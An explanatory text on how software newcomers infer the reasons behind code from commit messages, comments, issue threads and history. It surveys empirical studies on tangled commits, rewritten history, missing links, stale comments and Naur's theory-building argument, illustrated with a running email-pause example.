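Dhaouadi and colleagues chose this component because they expected good explanations there, and they warn against applying their results to other projects or even to the rest of the kernel. Five developers wrote about half of the commits. The labels also don't distinguish Need from Alternatives or Constraints, so the dataset can't show whether kernel developers record rejected options more often than Java developers do. The share of rationale sentences stayed fairly steady from year to year, which shows that a project can keep up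 the habit of giving reasons. Dhaouadi and colleagues also discuss Li and Ahmed's research on 32 Apache projects, which found that the quality of messages declined over time.

### What the commit log alone can tell a reader

The commit log is the list of commits with their authors, dates and messages. In the five Java projects, someone reading only the log would find a Goal for 60 of the 63 commits, a Need for 10, and none of the other seven components.

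When a commit message doesn't state a Need, a reader can't tell for sure from the log whether it was recorded elsewhere. The Need was missing from 53 messages. For 24 of these commits, the annotators found it in another artifact, usually a pull request or an issue, and for the other 29 they found it nowhere. Further reading therefore has a slightly less than even chance of turning up a Need. Missing alternatives are also ambiguous. If a message mentions none, the author may never have considered any, the team may have debated them in an issue thread, or the author may have tried one and told nobody, as Ruth did.

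In a project whose commit messages are as detailed as the kernel's, the log is worth reading closely first. Where most messages are a single line, the log is mainly useful for finding the right pull request or issue.

Ruth's message is better than most, but someone who had only the log wouldn't know about the limit of 30 messages a minute. Cutting the pause to one second, as Daniel suggested in his review, would look to them like a harmless way to speed up the nightly run.

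## How far can commit histories, comments and issue threads be trusted?

Even a detailed commit message, comment or issue thread can mislead a newcomer. Its author may have described only part of a change, or someone may have changed the code later without updating the description. These errors are mostly honest, and a reader who knows how they arise can often catch them.

### Commits that mix purposes

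Suppose Ruth had also reworded the subject line of the reminder email and committed that change together with the pause. A newcomer who used git blame to look up the subject line would find the message "Pause between reminder emails so the provider accepts them all." They might conclude that the provider had rejected the old wording, even though the message is accurate and refers only to the pause.

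In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) tried to measure how often developers combine changes with different purposes in one commit. They examined more than 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects, all with messages that referred to a resolved issue. They classified a commit as tangled only if they had no doubt that it served more than one purpose. Some messages made this clear by naming two issues or mentioning cleanup alongside the fix.

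Between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes in each project were tangled. These are minimum figures because the researchers could not classify most of the fixes. They were outsiders to all five projects and read messages and diffs much as a newcomer would. Of 3,047 bug fixes, they judged 298 tangled and 251 single-purpose, and left 2,498, about four in five, undecided. They reached a verdict on every bug fix only in the smallest project, Jaxen, where five of 31 were tangled.

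According to Herzig and Zeller, tangled commits "do not cause trouble in development", and nobody should forbid them. If a misleading method name caused a bug, for example, it makes sense for the developer to rename the method in the same commit as the fix. But Codoban and colleagues' survey showed that people who read the history later are less happy with tangled commits.

For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues recruited dozens of researchers to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labeled each line, and a label counted if at least three of them agreed.

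Only 25% of the changed lines helped to fix the bug, but another 40% were changes to tests and 14% were documentation, both of which usually belong with a fix. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49% of the changed lines were part of the fix. The annotators agreed that 7.8% of commits had at least one line of refactoring in production code, and that 2.9% had an unrelated improvement there.

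The kind of tangling that would mislead Ruth's successor therefore seems fairly uncommon, at least in bug fixes. But the annotators failed to agree on 14% of the changed lines in production code, mostly over whether a line was part of the fix or unrelated to it, so the true rates could be much higher.

Whitespace changes can also lead newcomers to the wrong commit message. If a developer indents an old line while fixing a bug nearby, git blame attributes the line to the bug fix. Almost half of the commits altered whitespace somewhere in the production code. The -w option makes git blame ignore these changes.

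### History that someone has rewritten

Developers can also change the record. Bird, Rigby and colleagues (2009) warned researchers in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* that Git's history is "revisionist". With an operation called rebasing, a developer can reorder commits, delete some, or squash several into one. Developers often do this to clean up their work before sharing it, so the official repository may not show how the code was developed.

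If Ruth had committed her attempt at resending, she could have removed it this way before opening the pull request, and her successor would have seen the same single line and the same message. AcaWiki's summary of *The promises and perils of mining git* lists a related danger, that the accessible history may contain only the commits that succeeded.

In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) measured how often people rewrite published commit history. They used Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly visits public repositories and keeps what it finds. If a commit was present at one visit and missing at the next, somebody had altered the history.

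Someone had altered the commit history in 1.1% of 111 million repositories. The rate was about 3.4% among popular repositories, those that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). About 38% of the alterations were on branches that hold pull requests, where tidying up is normal, and 11% were on main branches, which people expect to be stable. In about 8% of the commits that someone altered directly, the message changed but the files stayed the same.

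The archive can't detect history that a developer rewrote before publishing it or between two of its visits, so 1.1% isn't the chance that a project's history is incomplete. Failed attempts are most likely to disappear in these undetected rewrites.

Even a project with a good record, such as the Linux kernel, can have much of its development missing from the official history. German, Adams and Hassan (2016), in *Continuously Mining Distributed Version Control Systems*, checked the kernel developers' public repositories several times a day to catch commits before anyone moved or deleted them. They found significantly more development activity there than in the official repository. Kernel developers rebase their work and cherry-pick (copy the useful part of someone's changes and leave the rest). German and colleagues found that both practices make the commit date and the committer's name unreliable.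 The detailed kernel messages that Dhaouadi and colleagues studied come from this cleaned-up history, so they explain the version that was accepted.

Once someone has squashed several commits into one, it is hard to recover the original divisions. For *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), Lin, Zhou and Li took 800 sequences of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects and combined each sequence into a single diff. They asked four AI coding agents to divide each diff back into commits without access to the history. They scored the results on a scale where 1 means the grouping matches the developer's and 0 means it is no better than chance. The best agent scored 0.46, compared with 0.34 for making one commit per file.

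Developers can sensibly split the same work in different ways, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad division. On 151 of the runs, the researchers also undid one proposed commit at a time and checked whether the resulting test failures stayed within that commit. On this check, the best agent did almost as well as the original developers (0.917 against 0.922). An agent can therefore produce a usable history from a squashed change, but that history is not a record of what the developer was doing.

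### Fixes without a link to the issue

Ruth's successor found the explanation because her message included "#212". Without it, they would have had to search the issue tracker for a complaint about missing emails, which they might not have thought to do while wondering why a program was slow.

In *The Missing Links*, Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010) investigated how many links between commits and bug reports were missing from the Apache web server's records. A core developer reviewed all 493 commits from a six-week period and identified those that fixed bugs, whether or not their messages said so. Some of the bugs had never been entered in the issue tracker because people had dealt with them on the mailing list. A newcomer who searched only the tracker would have found nothing about these bugs and might have assumed that nobody had discussed them.

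Herzig and Zeller could link only about 7,200 of the roughly 36,000 commits in the five projects they studied, or 20%, to a resolved issue. Many of the other commits never had an issue, but a reader can't tell from the commit alone whether nobody discussed the change or its author forgot to add the issue number.

The missing links may also follow a pattern. If developers add issue numbers more carefully for serious bugs, for example, a newcomer who learns about a project through its linked issues will get a distorted idea of why people usually change the code. Herzig and Zeller quote Bird and colleagues, who called this kind of bias "a critical problem" for models that predict bugs.

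### Comments that no longer match the code

Comments are convenient to read because they are next to the code. But developers can easily forget to update them when the code changes, because a wrong comment doesn't break the program.

Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, traced how code and comments changed together over the history of 1,500 Java projects. Most code changes left the related comment unchanged. They also examined 500 commits by hand to identify the kinds of inconsistency that developers later fix.

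A comment that stays the same when the code changes is not necessarily outdated. If it describes what a method is for, a developer can rewrite the whole method without making the comment false. A bug fix may make a comment true for the first time, if the code had never done what the comment described. In Herbold and colleagues' data, about half of the bug-fixing commits changed some documentation in the production code, but the other half did not necessarily leave false comments behind.

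A comment that explains a reason can become false even if nobody changes the code, because the reason may lie outside the program. Suppose Ruth had written "provider accepts 30 messages a minute" instead of "not too fast". This would have saved her successor a search, but the comment would become false if the library signed a new contract in July with a limit of 100. Her actual comment would stay true, mainly because it is so vague. The specific comment is still better, since a newcomer can call the provider and check it.

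### Comments that admit a shortcut

Developers sometimes admit in a comment that their code is a hack, a temporary fix or something to redo later. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. Technical debt is a shortcut that saves time now but makes later work harder.

In *An Exploratory Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Potdar and Shihab (2014) read the comments of four large open-source projects and found comments admitting to technical debt in between 2.4% and 31% of the files, depending on the project.

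These comments are unusually good evidence of intent. The author states that the code is a hack, which some developers in LaToza and Myers's survey found hard to establish. A reader can usually believe this, because developers have little reason to call good code a hack. The comments also state the Maturity Stage, which developers rarely record elsewhere. If Ruth had added "temporary, until the new contract in July", her successor would have known that she never meant the pause to last.

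The admission doesn't show whether the author's plan still holds. Potdar and Shihab found that developers later removed between 26% and 64% of the admitted shortcuts, depending on the project, so many shortcuts meant to be temporary remain. After two years, other parts of the program may depend on them. A newcomer who finds "remove this later" learns what the author hoped for but still needs to check whether removing the code is safe.

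### Proposals that look like decisions

People in an issue thread are still making up their minds. Anyone who skims Ruth's thread will see Daniel's clear suggestion to use the provider's bulk service and may remember it as the solution. Ruth's reply that the service costs extra and has to wait until July is easier to miss.

In *Analysis and Detection of Information Types of Open Source Software Issue Discussions*, Arya, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied 4,656 sentences from 15 complex issue threads in three projects, or about 310 sentences per thread. They sorted the sentences into 16 types, including attempts to reproduce the bug, discussion of solutions, workarounds, progress reports and social conversation. A newcomer who wants to know why the team chose a solution has to find a few sentences among these.

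Design comes up in only a minority of discussions. Brunet, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Do Developers Discuss Design?*, trained a program to recognize design discussions and applied it to about 102,000 discussions in commits, issues and pull requests from 77 projects. On average, about a quarter were about design. Viviani, Famelis and colleagues (2018), in *What Design Topics Do Developers Discuss?*, used paragraphs instead of whole discussions, and sorted 275 paragraphs about design from pull requests by topic. Paragraphs are a sensible unit because developers often raise design questions in the middle of conversations about something else, in threads whose titles don't mention them.

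Even threads that researchers select for their design content are mostly about other things. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs*, picked ten issues from each of three large projects (Flink, Solr and Cassandra) because they involved architectural questions such as caching and authentication. Annotators labeled each of the 2,092 sentences and found 343 that described a solution and 425 that argued for or against one. The remaining 1,324, or 63%, were unrelated to either.

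A "solution" in this dataset is anything that someone proposed. The labels don't show which proposals the team adopted, so a reader who found all 343 sentences would still have to work that out. The arguments help, but they can be far from the proposals they concern, and several debates may run at the same time. In one Cassandra thread, the first comment proposes a solution and argues for it, and the second argues against it. A reader who stopped after the first comment would have a well-reasoned case for the design but wouldn't know that another developer had disputed it.

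An issue thread may not contain the final decision, because developers can agree on one approach there and change it during code review, or close the thread without writing down what they decided.

### Would a tidied account be better?

Parnas and Clements argued in 1986 that readers don't need the true history. Their essay, *A Rational Design Process*, describes an ideal in which designers derive each decision from the requirements, in order, with a good reason for each step. They point out that nobody works this way, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers discover important facts only once they have started building, and people make mistakes.

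In "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It", Parnas and Clements advise designers to "fake" the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced and correcting them as the design changes. They compare this to mathematics. Mathematicians rarely publish the first proof they find. They simplify it, because readers want to know why the theorem is true and don't need to repeat the confusion that led to it. Similarly, maintainers want to understand the program as it is now.

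If the account leaves out everything that failed, a newcomer may try the same things again, as Ruth's successor might with resending.

Parnas and Clements anticipated this and recommend that designers record the alternatives they rejected, including why they considered each one and why they rejected it. The account they want is in a tidy order but includes the dead ends that matter. Ruth would need only one sentence, "Resending refused messages gets our account locked for an hour." That would help her successor more than a complete series of abandoned commits, which would show what she tried but not necessarily what went wrong.

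This advice is a good answer for teams that follow it, but developers often follow only the first half. They squash and rebase until the history looks orderly, but rarely write down the options they rejected, as the Java commits showed. Designers also can't wait long to record their reasons. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which 74% of respondents said they forget the reasons behind their own design decisions.

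A tidied account also tends to give a reason for every choice, including those nobody thought about, and listing the rejected alternatives doesn't solve this. If Ruth had picked two seconds because it was the first number that worked, and calculated the limit afterwards, a rational account would present the calculation as her reason. This does no harm as long as the calculation is correct. But if the author copied a value from another program, a newcomer is better off knowing that, because then they can change it with less worry. Teams can keep the original history alongside the tidy version.

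### Checking a trace against the code

A reader can first compare the commit message with the diff, checking whether the stated purpose requires each change. Ruth's stated purpose explains the pause between emails but not the new subject line, so the reader has to look elsewhere for the reason for that change.

Software can catch the worst mismatches between descriptions and code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) applied a similarity score to 23,247 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched the code poorly. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Routine chores and refactoring had higher rates than new features, so their descriptions deserve a closer look. A description can pass such a test and still leave out a small unrelated change.

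The second check is to compare the age of a comment with the age of the code it describes. Git blame shows a date for every line. If the code is newer, the reader should check whether any commits made since the comment changed what it describes. The dates can mislead when a comment shares a line with code, as Ruth's does. If a colleague later shortens the pause to one second, git blame will show the colleague's name and date for the whole line, although "not too fast" is still Ruth's. The reader could find this out by using git log -L to list the line's earlier versions. Dates in the repository won't show that a comment became false because of a new contract.

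To find out which proposal in an issue thread developers adopted, a reader can compare the proposals with the merged diff, then return to the thread for the arguments about the one it implements. It also helps to check that nobody reversed the change later. In Ruth's case, the diff contains a pause and no call to the bulk service, so the developers didn't adopt Daniel's suggestion. According to the thread, the contract ruled it out until July. Two years later, the newcomer would have to ask the library whether the contract still rules it out.

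## How does a reader infer a reason when the author cannot be asked?

When the author is gone and the record doesn't explain a decision, a newcomer has to guess the reason and check the guess against the remaining evidence. Researchers study this guessing as part of program comprehension, the study of how people come to understand code.

### From an odd line to a reason

Suppose Ruth's commit message had been only "Add pause", with no issue number. Her successor would first notice that the line is odd. Sending an email doesn't require a two-second wait, so somebody must have wanted one.

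Noticing this takes some idea of what the program should look like. Ruven Brooks, who proposed one of the early theories of program comprehension, thought that programmers work from the top down, guessing what the whole program must do and then looking in the code for the parts they expect. According to Allen, Park and Kelleher in *DevTales*, this approach requires programmers to understand the problem before they trace how the developers turned their solution into code. A newcomer who knows how libraries get late books back would expect code that finds readers with late books and writes to them, but the pause does neither.

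Programmers also work from the bottom up, reading individual lines until they see a larger purpose, and they usually mix the two approaches. Corritore and Wiedenbeck found that professionals strongly tended to work from the top down with object-oriented programs, which consist of units that combine data with the code that handles it.

The reader then guesses at the reason. Stanley Letovsky, another early theorist, called such guesses conjectures and distinguished those about why code exists from those about what it does and how. Vans (1996) lists hypotheses among the common elements of theories in this field. Ruth's successor might suspect a limit at the mail provider, an attempt to reduce the load on the library's own server, or a leftover from debugging. Having more than one hypothesis helps because the reader can then look for evidence that tells them apart.

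In *Problem Solving*, a university lecture, LaToza (2023) describes the next stage as choosing a strategy for gathering evidence from the code, outside resources or teammates. With the author gone, the best place to start is usually the commit that introduced the line, which may be several versions back. The other changes in that commit are also evidence. For example, if Ruth had added a test in the same commit in which the provider refuses a message, the debugging hypothesis would look much weaker.

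The reader follows any links from the commit to the pull request and the issue, and checks the dates. A complaint filed after the commit can't have prompted it, although it may describe the same problem.

Then the reader should look for evidence against the favorite hypothesis, a step that is easy to skip. Ruth's vague comment fits an overloaded server as well as a provider's limit. If the server was the problem, other heavy jobs should have pauses too, and the reader can check whether they do. The reader can also remove the line and see what breaks, but this can mislead. The library's tests probably don't send 143 real emails, so they would pass without the pause.

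A reader can stop investigating when the remaining explanations would all lead to the same action. For example, someone needs to know why a loop contains a pause before deleting the pause, but not before renaming a variable in the loop.

### Was it overlooked or intended?

In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (2007), LaToza, Garlan and colleagues watched 13 developers infer reasons from little more than the code, its comments and a page about the main parts of the program. The developers couldn't look up bug reports or ask anyone about the code. They worked on jEdit, an open-source text editor with about 55,000 lines of Java, and had an hour and a half for each of two tasks.

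One task concerned folding, which lets a user hide a block of text. After an edit, jEdit's stored information about the folds can be out of date, and the program recalculates it only when other code requests it. The researchers pointed the developers to a line that requests this information only to trigger the recalculation, then discards the result. They called this bad design and told the developers to find out why the code was written this way and improve it.

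LaToza and colleagues describe how developers look for facts about the code, criticize them, explain them and propose changes to them. Explaining a fact means finding another fact that it is meant to make true. One developer explained the odd line by imagining a user who deletes some text. The deletion can change which lines belong to a fold, so the screen needs fresh information after every edit. Nobody else found this explanation, and it led the developer to a better place for the recalculation.

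The researchers called three participants experts, with 3, 10 and 10.5 years in industry, and the other ten novices, with three years at most. The experts understood more of what they read, though they read no more of the code than the novices. One expert took about a minute to see that the code was updating a cache, a stored copy of earlier results. A novice who had spent ten minutes reading the same code still hadn't noticed that it changed anything. A reader who recognizes a cache can also infer a likely reason for it, since programmers usually keep a cache to avoid repeating slow work.

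Developers who couldn't explain a piece of code had to decide whether its author had overlooked a better way or had written it to satisfy a hidden constraint. Those who assumed an oversight sometimes introduced bugs. One novice deleted an odd line after failing to work out why it was necessary. Developers left the code alone when they assumed a hidden constraint, and three novices gave up on promising changes for this reason. One expert also rejected a promising change because of a false belief he hadn't checked.

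Some developers judged the author to decide whether there was a reason for the code. After 35 minutes, one expert thought the original developers were too good to have knowingly put code in the wrong place, so they must have had a reason. Two minutes later he found another poor choice and changed his mind about them. This approach is reasonable, but a newcomer often has only a few files to judge by, and good developers also take shortcuts.

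A false belief about what code does can also lead a reader to infer a false reason for it. One developer wrongly believed that switching between files triggered a piece of code. He explained this by supposing that jEdit incorrectly treated the switch as an edit, and he then wanted to fix this nonexistent bug. Each step followed from the one before, so to find the error he would have had to go back and check his first belief.

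The comparison included only three experts, so it is more useful as description than as proof. The researchers chose what to compare after watching the sessions. They also counted the developer with three years' experience as an expert partly because he had made the same changes as the other two on one task. The finding that experts made better changes therefore follows partly from how the researchers defined an expert.

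### A deletion in OkHttp

The developers in the jEdit study had only the code, but a newcomer to OkHttp, one of the five Java projects described earlier, can also use the written record. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* includes an OkHttp commit with the message "Dropping ALPN support". ALPN (Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation) lets a program tell a server which protocols it supports while the two set up an encrypted connection. The commit removed the ALPN code from Platform.java.

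A newcomer who expects a web library to support ALPN finds no code for it, and so has no lines to run `git blame` on. The command `git log -S` can help because it finds commits that changed how many times a piece of text appears, so searching for "ALPN" should bring up the deletion. The commit message then gives the Goal, but there is probably also a reason behind it, since people don't usually remove a working feature without one.

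The class comment in Platform.java mentions that Android 4.4 has a concurrency bug, a fault that appears when several parts of a program run at once. This suggests that ALPN support may not have been working properly after all, but the comment gives little detail. Issues 647 and 666, both linked to the commit, describe the problem that constitutes the Need. The function that sets the list of ALPN protocols wasn't thread-safe, so two parts of a program that called it at the same time could interfere with each other and cause a crash inside libssl.so, the encryption library.

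Issue 666 also records the Alternatives developers considered, which were small code changes to work around the bug until a permanent fix in Android was widely available. The newcomer can only guess that they preferred deletion because it was the surest way to stop the crashes.

The newcomer also learns from the reference to a permanent fix that the problem was in Android, so the case for leaving ALPN out gets weaker as people replace their old phones. Neither the commit message nor the deleted code would have shown this.

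### Why the code fits several reasons

Suppose the newcomer has found the diff but none of the discussion. The developers may have deleted the code in response to crashes, because hardly any servers used ALPN, or because they were about to replace it with a new version. The last two explanations are invented for this example, as are all the numbers below.

Suppose the newcomer gives the crash a probability of 0.2 and the other two reasons 0.4 each. All three would lead a developer to delete the same lines, so the diff is equally likely under each, and reading it more carefully doesn't change the probabilities.

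Then the newcomer finds a report of a crash in the ALPN code. The chance of finding such a report is 0.9 if crashes were the reason for the deletion, but only 0.05 if either of the other reasons is correct, since the report would then be there by coincidence.

| Candidate reason | Probability before and after reading the diff | Chance of finding a crash report if this is the reason | Probability after finding the report |
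|---|---|---|---|
| ALPN crashed on some phones | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Hardly any servers used ALPN | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| A new version was on its way | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The newcomer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of finding the report, which gives 0.18, 0.02 and 0.02. Dividing 0.18 by the total, 0.22, gives the crash a probability of about 0.82, so it is now the most likely reason, although it started as the least likely.

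Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence fits its rivals equally well. The diff leaves the reason underdetermined in this sense, and it matters because a maintainer who wants ALPN back would do something different in each case:

- If ALPN crashed, they should restore it only on versions of Android with the fix, and test it with many connections at once.
- If hardly any servers used it, they should find out whether that is still true, and can then restore the old code without worrying about crashes.
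- If a new version was on its way, they should look for unfinished work before restoring anything.

Diffs sometimes contain evidence of the reason for a change. If the developers had switched ALPN off only on Android 4.4, the crash would have been a more likely explanation, because the other two aren't specific to one version of Android.

The crash report is weaker evidence when such reports are common. In a busy project where people complain about everything, the chance of finding one might be 0.5 even if developers deleted the code for another reason. The same calculation then gives a probability of only 0.31 that the crash was the reason. A newcomer who stops after finding one relevant complaint can easily be too confident.

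A newcomer can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they treat the class comment as a second report of equal strength, the probability rises to about 0.99. But whoever wrote the comment may have taken the reason from the issue, in which case the comment adds very little evidence.

The bigger problem is that this arithmetic only compares reasons the newcomer has already thought of. Ruth's successor might list several possible reasons for choosing a pause over resending, with probabilities that add up to one, and the list would probably still omit "the provider locked our account for an hour".

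### Naur's case that text is not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that better records could never solve this problem completely. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will always need to change a program, because the part of the world that it deals with changes.
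2. To change it well, they need what Naur calls a theory of the program. He takes the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do the work and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.
3. This theory goes beyond the documents. A programmer who has it can relate each part of the program to the world, say why that part is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.
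4. Nobody can reduce the recognition of such similarities to rules, any more than they can write down rules for recognizing a face or a tune.
5. The theory therefore exists only in people. A program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. To revive it, a new team has to build a theory again, and Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone.

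His main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and the first group's advice, but in several major cases they still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure could already do. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later programmers took over without this help. After about ten years, a member of the first group learned that the original design was still visible, but all the additions had made it ineffective.

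This is good evidence that documents are often not enough, but weaker evidence that they can't be enough. Naur reports that the documentation discussed the neglected features at length, so the second group had the reasons in writing and failed to apply them. He could answer that knowing when a passage applies is the kind of knowledge he means. Still, people learn to recognize faces and tunes from examples, without rules, and a repository has plenty of examples of earlier changes. The fourth premise doesn't rule out a patient reader learning from them.

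Naur also softens the fifth premise by allowing that a new team can build some theory. He thinks new programmers rarely start without any knowledge of the old theory. But he warns that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite match the code. He usually considers it better to throw the code away and let the new team solve the problem from scratch, which would cost no more.

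Rewriting Ruth's program from scratch sounds risky, because a new team would probably repeat her failed attempt at resending. The old code at least has the pause in it, even if nobody knows why.

More importantly, much of what newcomers are missing is not the kind of knowledge Naur thought impossible to write down. Examples include the locked account and many of the reasons behind the Java commits. Naur's argument explains why even a complete record would leave gaps, but most projects are far from having one.

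Replies to Naur differ on how much of the theory the code can hold. Barn and Clark accept his view and want the idea of a theory to underpin the design process, with new tools to support it. The blogger codepoetics recalls in *Holding A Theory* that they first took Naur to mean that a program is the material trace of its authors' theory, expressed through its structure, and were disappointed on rereading to find that he meant something else. The jEdit study gives some support to that first reading. An expert who had never worked on the relevant part of the program recognized a cache within a minute, so some of the design was recoverable from the text, though only by a reader who already knew what caches are for.

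### What happens when developers leave

If Naur is right, a project should lose knowledge whenever developers leave. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this loss in the Chrome browser and a product of the telecommunications company Avaya. Using the same information that git blame provides, they counted a file as abandoned if developers who had since left the project were the last to change at least 90% of its lines.

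The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files this way per quarter, but the median was only 130 because a few quarters were far worse than the rest. The researchers used a measure that banks apply to financial risk to estimate that losses would average 797 files in the worst 5% of quarters. They had only eight quarters of data, so this estimate depends heavily on the curve they fitted.

In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium and Linux. They found the same uneven pattern, and in some projects the bad quarters were even worse compared with the average. In most of the projects, actual losses were smaller than in simulations where developers left at random, possibly because developers who have contributed a lot are less likely to leave.

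In five of the eight projects, more than half of the abandoned files were still there and still abandoned two years later. A newcomer to a large project can therefore expect to find code whose last editors have all left.

None of this shows how much anyone understood. The method assumes that only the last person to change a line understands it, so Daniel, who reviewed Ruth's change, wouldn't count. It also gives a line with a single bracket as much weight as any other. A file stops counting as abandoned once current developers have changed enough of it, even if they never found out why it was written that way.

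A fair test of Naur's claim about revival would involve a team that had only the text and could later compare its conclusions with the authors'. The three companies in Robillard's *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (2021) come fairly close to meeting the first condition. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers there about situations where they needed knowledge that had left with a colleague.

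Several developers had to guess what the code was for. One wondered why the original developers had ignored certain things, a question the jEdit developers also faced. Others couldn't tell whether the program was behaving correctly. When a customer complained, they could see from the code what the program did, but not whether anyone had intended it. Some searched old emails and past customer incidents, with mixed success.

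The teams did manage to rebuild a good deal by running the code in a debugger, meeting daily to discuss how it worked, and interviewing accountants who knew what an accounting program was supposed to do. One manager said that his team had known only the purpose of the software and had wasted a lot of time by not having an expert from the start. Another participant spent three or four long days just locating a problem. So Naur seems to be right about the effort required but probably too pessimistic about the outcome, at least where people around the project still know the business it serves.

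The interviews don't show whether the reconstructed reasons matched the original ones. A team can find a reason that explains the code and helps fix the customer's problem, yet still be wrong about the author's reason. That is good enough for many tasks, but not when the real reason was a constraint that still applies and that nobody has rediscovered.

The interviews also complicate Naur's idea that the theory is held by people, because people forget. Some participants reached the original developer years later, but he told them he no longer remembered the feature. At one company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours a month, and the same team soon found that it had forgotten things it had never written down. One manager had taken notes while learning a procedure, but had to work out what they meant when first carrying it out alone.

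## How well do readers do when their answers are tested?

The teams Robillard interviewed rebuilt reasons that were good enough for their work, but nobody checked those reasons against the original ones. Such a check requires someone who already knows the right answer, ideally the author, and researchers have rarely arranged one. According to *Design rationale* (2008), many and perhaps most research projects on rationale in software had received little or no empirical evaluation.

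Existing experiments variously measure whether a reader can find a relevant artifact, state the author's reason correctly, or make a good change to the code. A reader can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

Suppose three newcomers look into Ruth's pause. Anna finds issue 212, which is the right artifact, but she skims it and wrongly concludes that the library already uses the bulk service. She would pass a test of searching, though she has the wrong reason for the pause. Ben correctly works out that the provider limits the number of messages, so he would pass a test of understanding. He then replaces the pause with code that resends refused messages, and the provider locks the account. Carla wrongly believes that the pause protects the library's own server, so she leaves it alone. The reminders keep arriving, and she would pass a test of results.

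### How many questions can a document answer?

In 1996, Karsenty studied designers who were reusing an earlier design and had documents that described it and explained the reasons for its decisions. Sutcliffe and Ryan report in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* that these documents answered 41% of the designers' questions, including questions about the reasons for decisions and possible alternatives. The unanswered questions included ones about interface properties and how the design carried out its functions.

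The 41% counts questions about more than design intent, so it doesn't measure how much of that intent a reader can recover. Many of the unanswered questions seem to have been about how the design worked, which a newcomer to a software project can often find out by reading the code or running it. The share could be much higher for questions about reasons alone. However, these designers had documents written to explain the reasons, and most repositories contain no such documents.

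The percentage also depends on what the designers thought to ask. Someone who wrongly assumes something has no reason to ask about it, so Carla's belief about the server would never show up in a count of questions. Kuffner studied designers' assumptions about a design as well as their questions, with the idea that a computer-aided design tool could check the assumptions.

Karsenty's figure therefore measures what the documents contained. It comes closest to the outcome of finding a relevant artifact, and an answer counts even if the designer misunderstood it. The case may not have involved programming. Sutcliffe and Ryan describe it as a mechanical engineering problem, but *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) describes it as the maintenance of a nine-month-old software project.

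Writing a document that answers such questions is also harder than it sounds. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught a notation called QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria) to about a dozen software designers from one company. In QOC, a designer writes a question, the possible answers, and the criteria that count for or against each. After about 20 minutes of instruction, the group had 15 minutes to sketch the choices involved in a safety device for a gas jet.

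The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the QOC notation itself, for example on whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Six of them later rated how well their diagram included the relevant options and criteria, giving it an average of 2.2 out of 7. The time limit and the unfamiliar notation probably explain much of this. Still, these designers had finished the discussion only minutes earlier and already thought the record had missed much of what mattered, so a later reader could hardly do better with it. Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used QOC again.

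### Do recorded reasons lead to better decisions?

Falessi and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they know the reasons for an earlier decision. Their scenario resembles a newcomer's situation. A team is about to start the second round of work on a hospital management system, the requirements have changed, and the original designers are no longer there to explain their choices.

The researchers documented some of the earlier decisions with a technique of their own, Decision Goals and Alternatives. The designer scores how important each goal is, then scores how well each alternative meets each goal. The technique builds on an older method that multiplies the two scores for each goal and adds up the results. Ruth's decision might have looked like this, with invented scores from 0 to 5:

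| Goal | Importance | Pause | Bulk service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reminder arrives | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No extra cost | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| The nightly run is short | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 46 | 30 |

If the library later gets a bigger budget and stops caring about cost, the importance of that goal falls to 0. The pause then scores 26 and the bulk service still scores 30, so the newcomer should switch to the bulk service. Someone who knew only that Ruth had chosen a pause would have to work all this out again.

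Fifty master's students took part after 11 hours of training. Each student reconsidered two of the experiment's ten decisions alone, one with the full documentation and the other with only the original choice, without the reasons for it. The students then met in teams of five, with one person for each role (such as hardware or data storage), and went through their decisions again together.

The researchers discarded data from eight students and one team who had rounded off their times. Of the remaining 42 students, 86% decided correctly with the documentation and 64% without it. They took about the same time either way (11 and 10 minutes). On one of the ten decisions, nobody chose correctly without the documentation, so some reasons were evidently both important and hard to guess.

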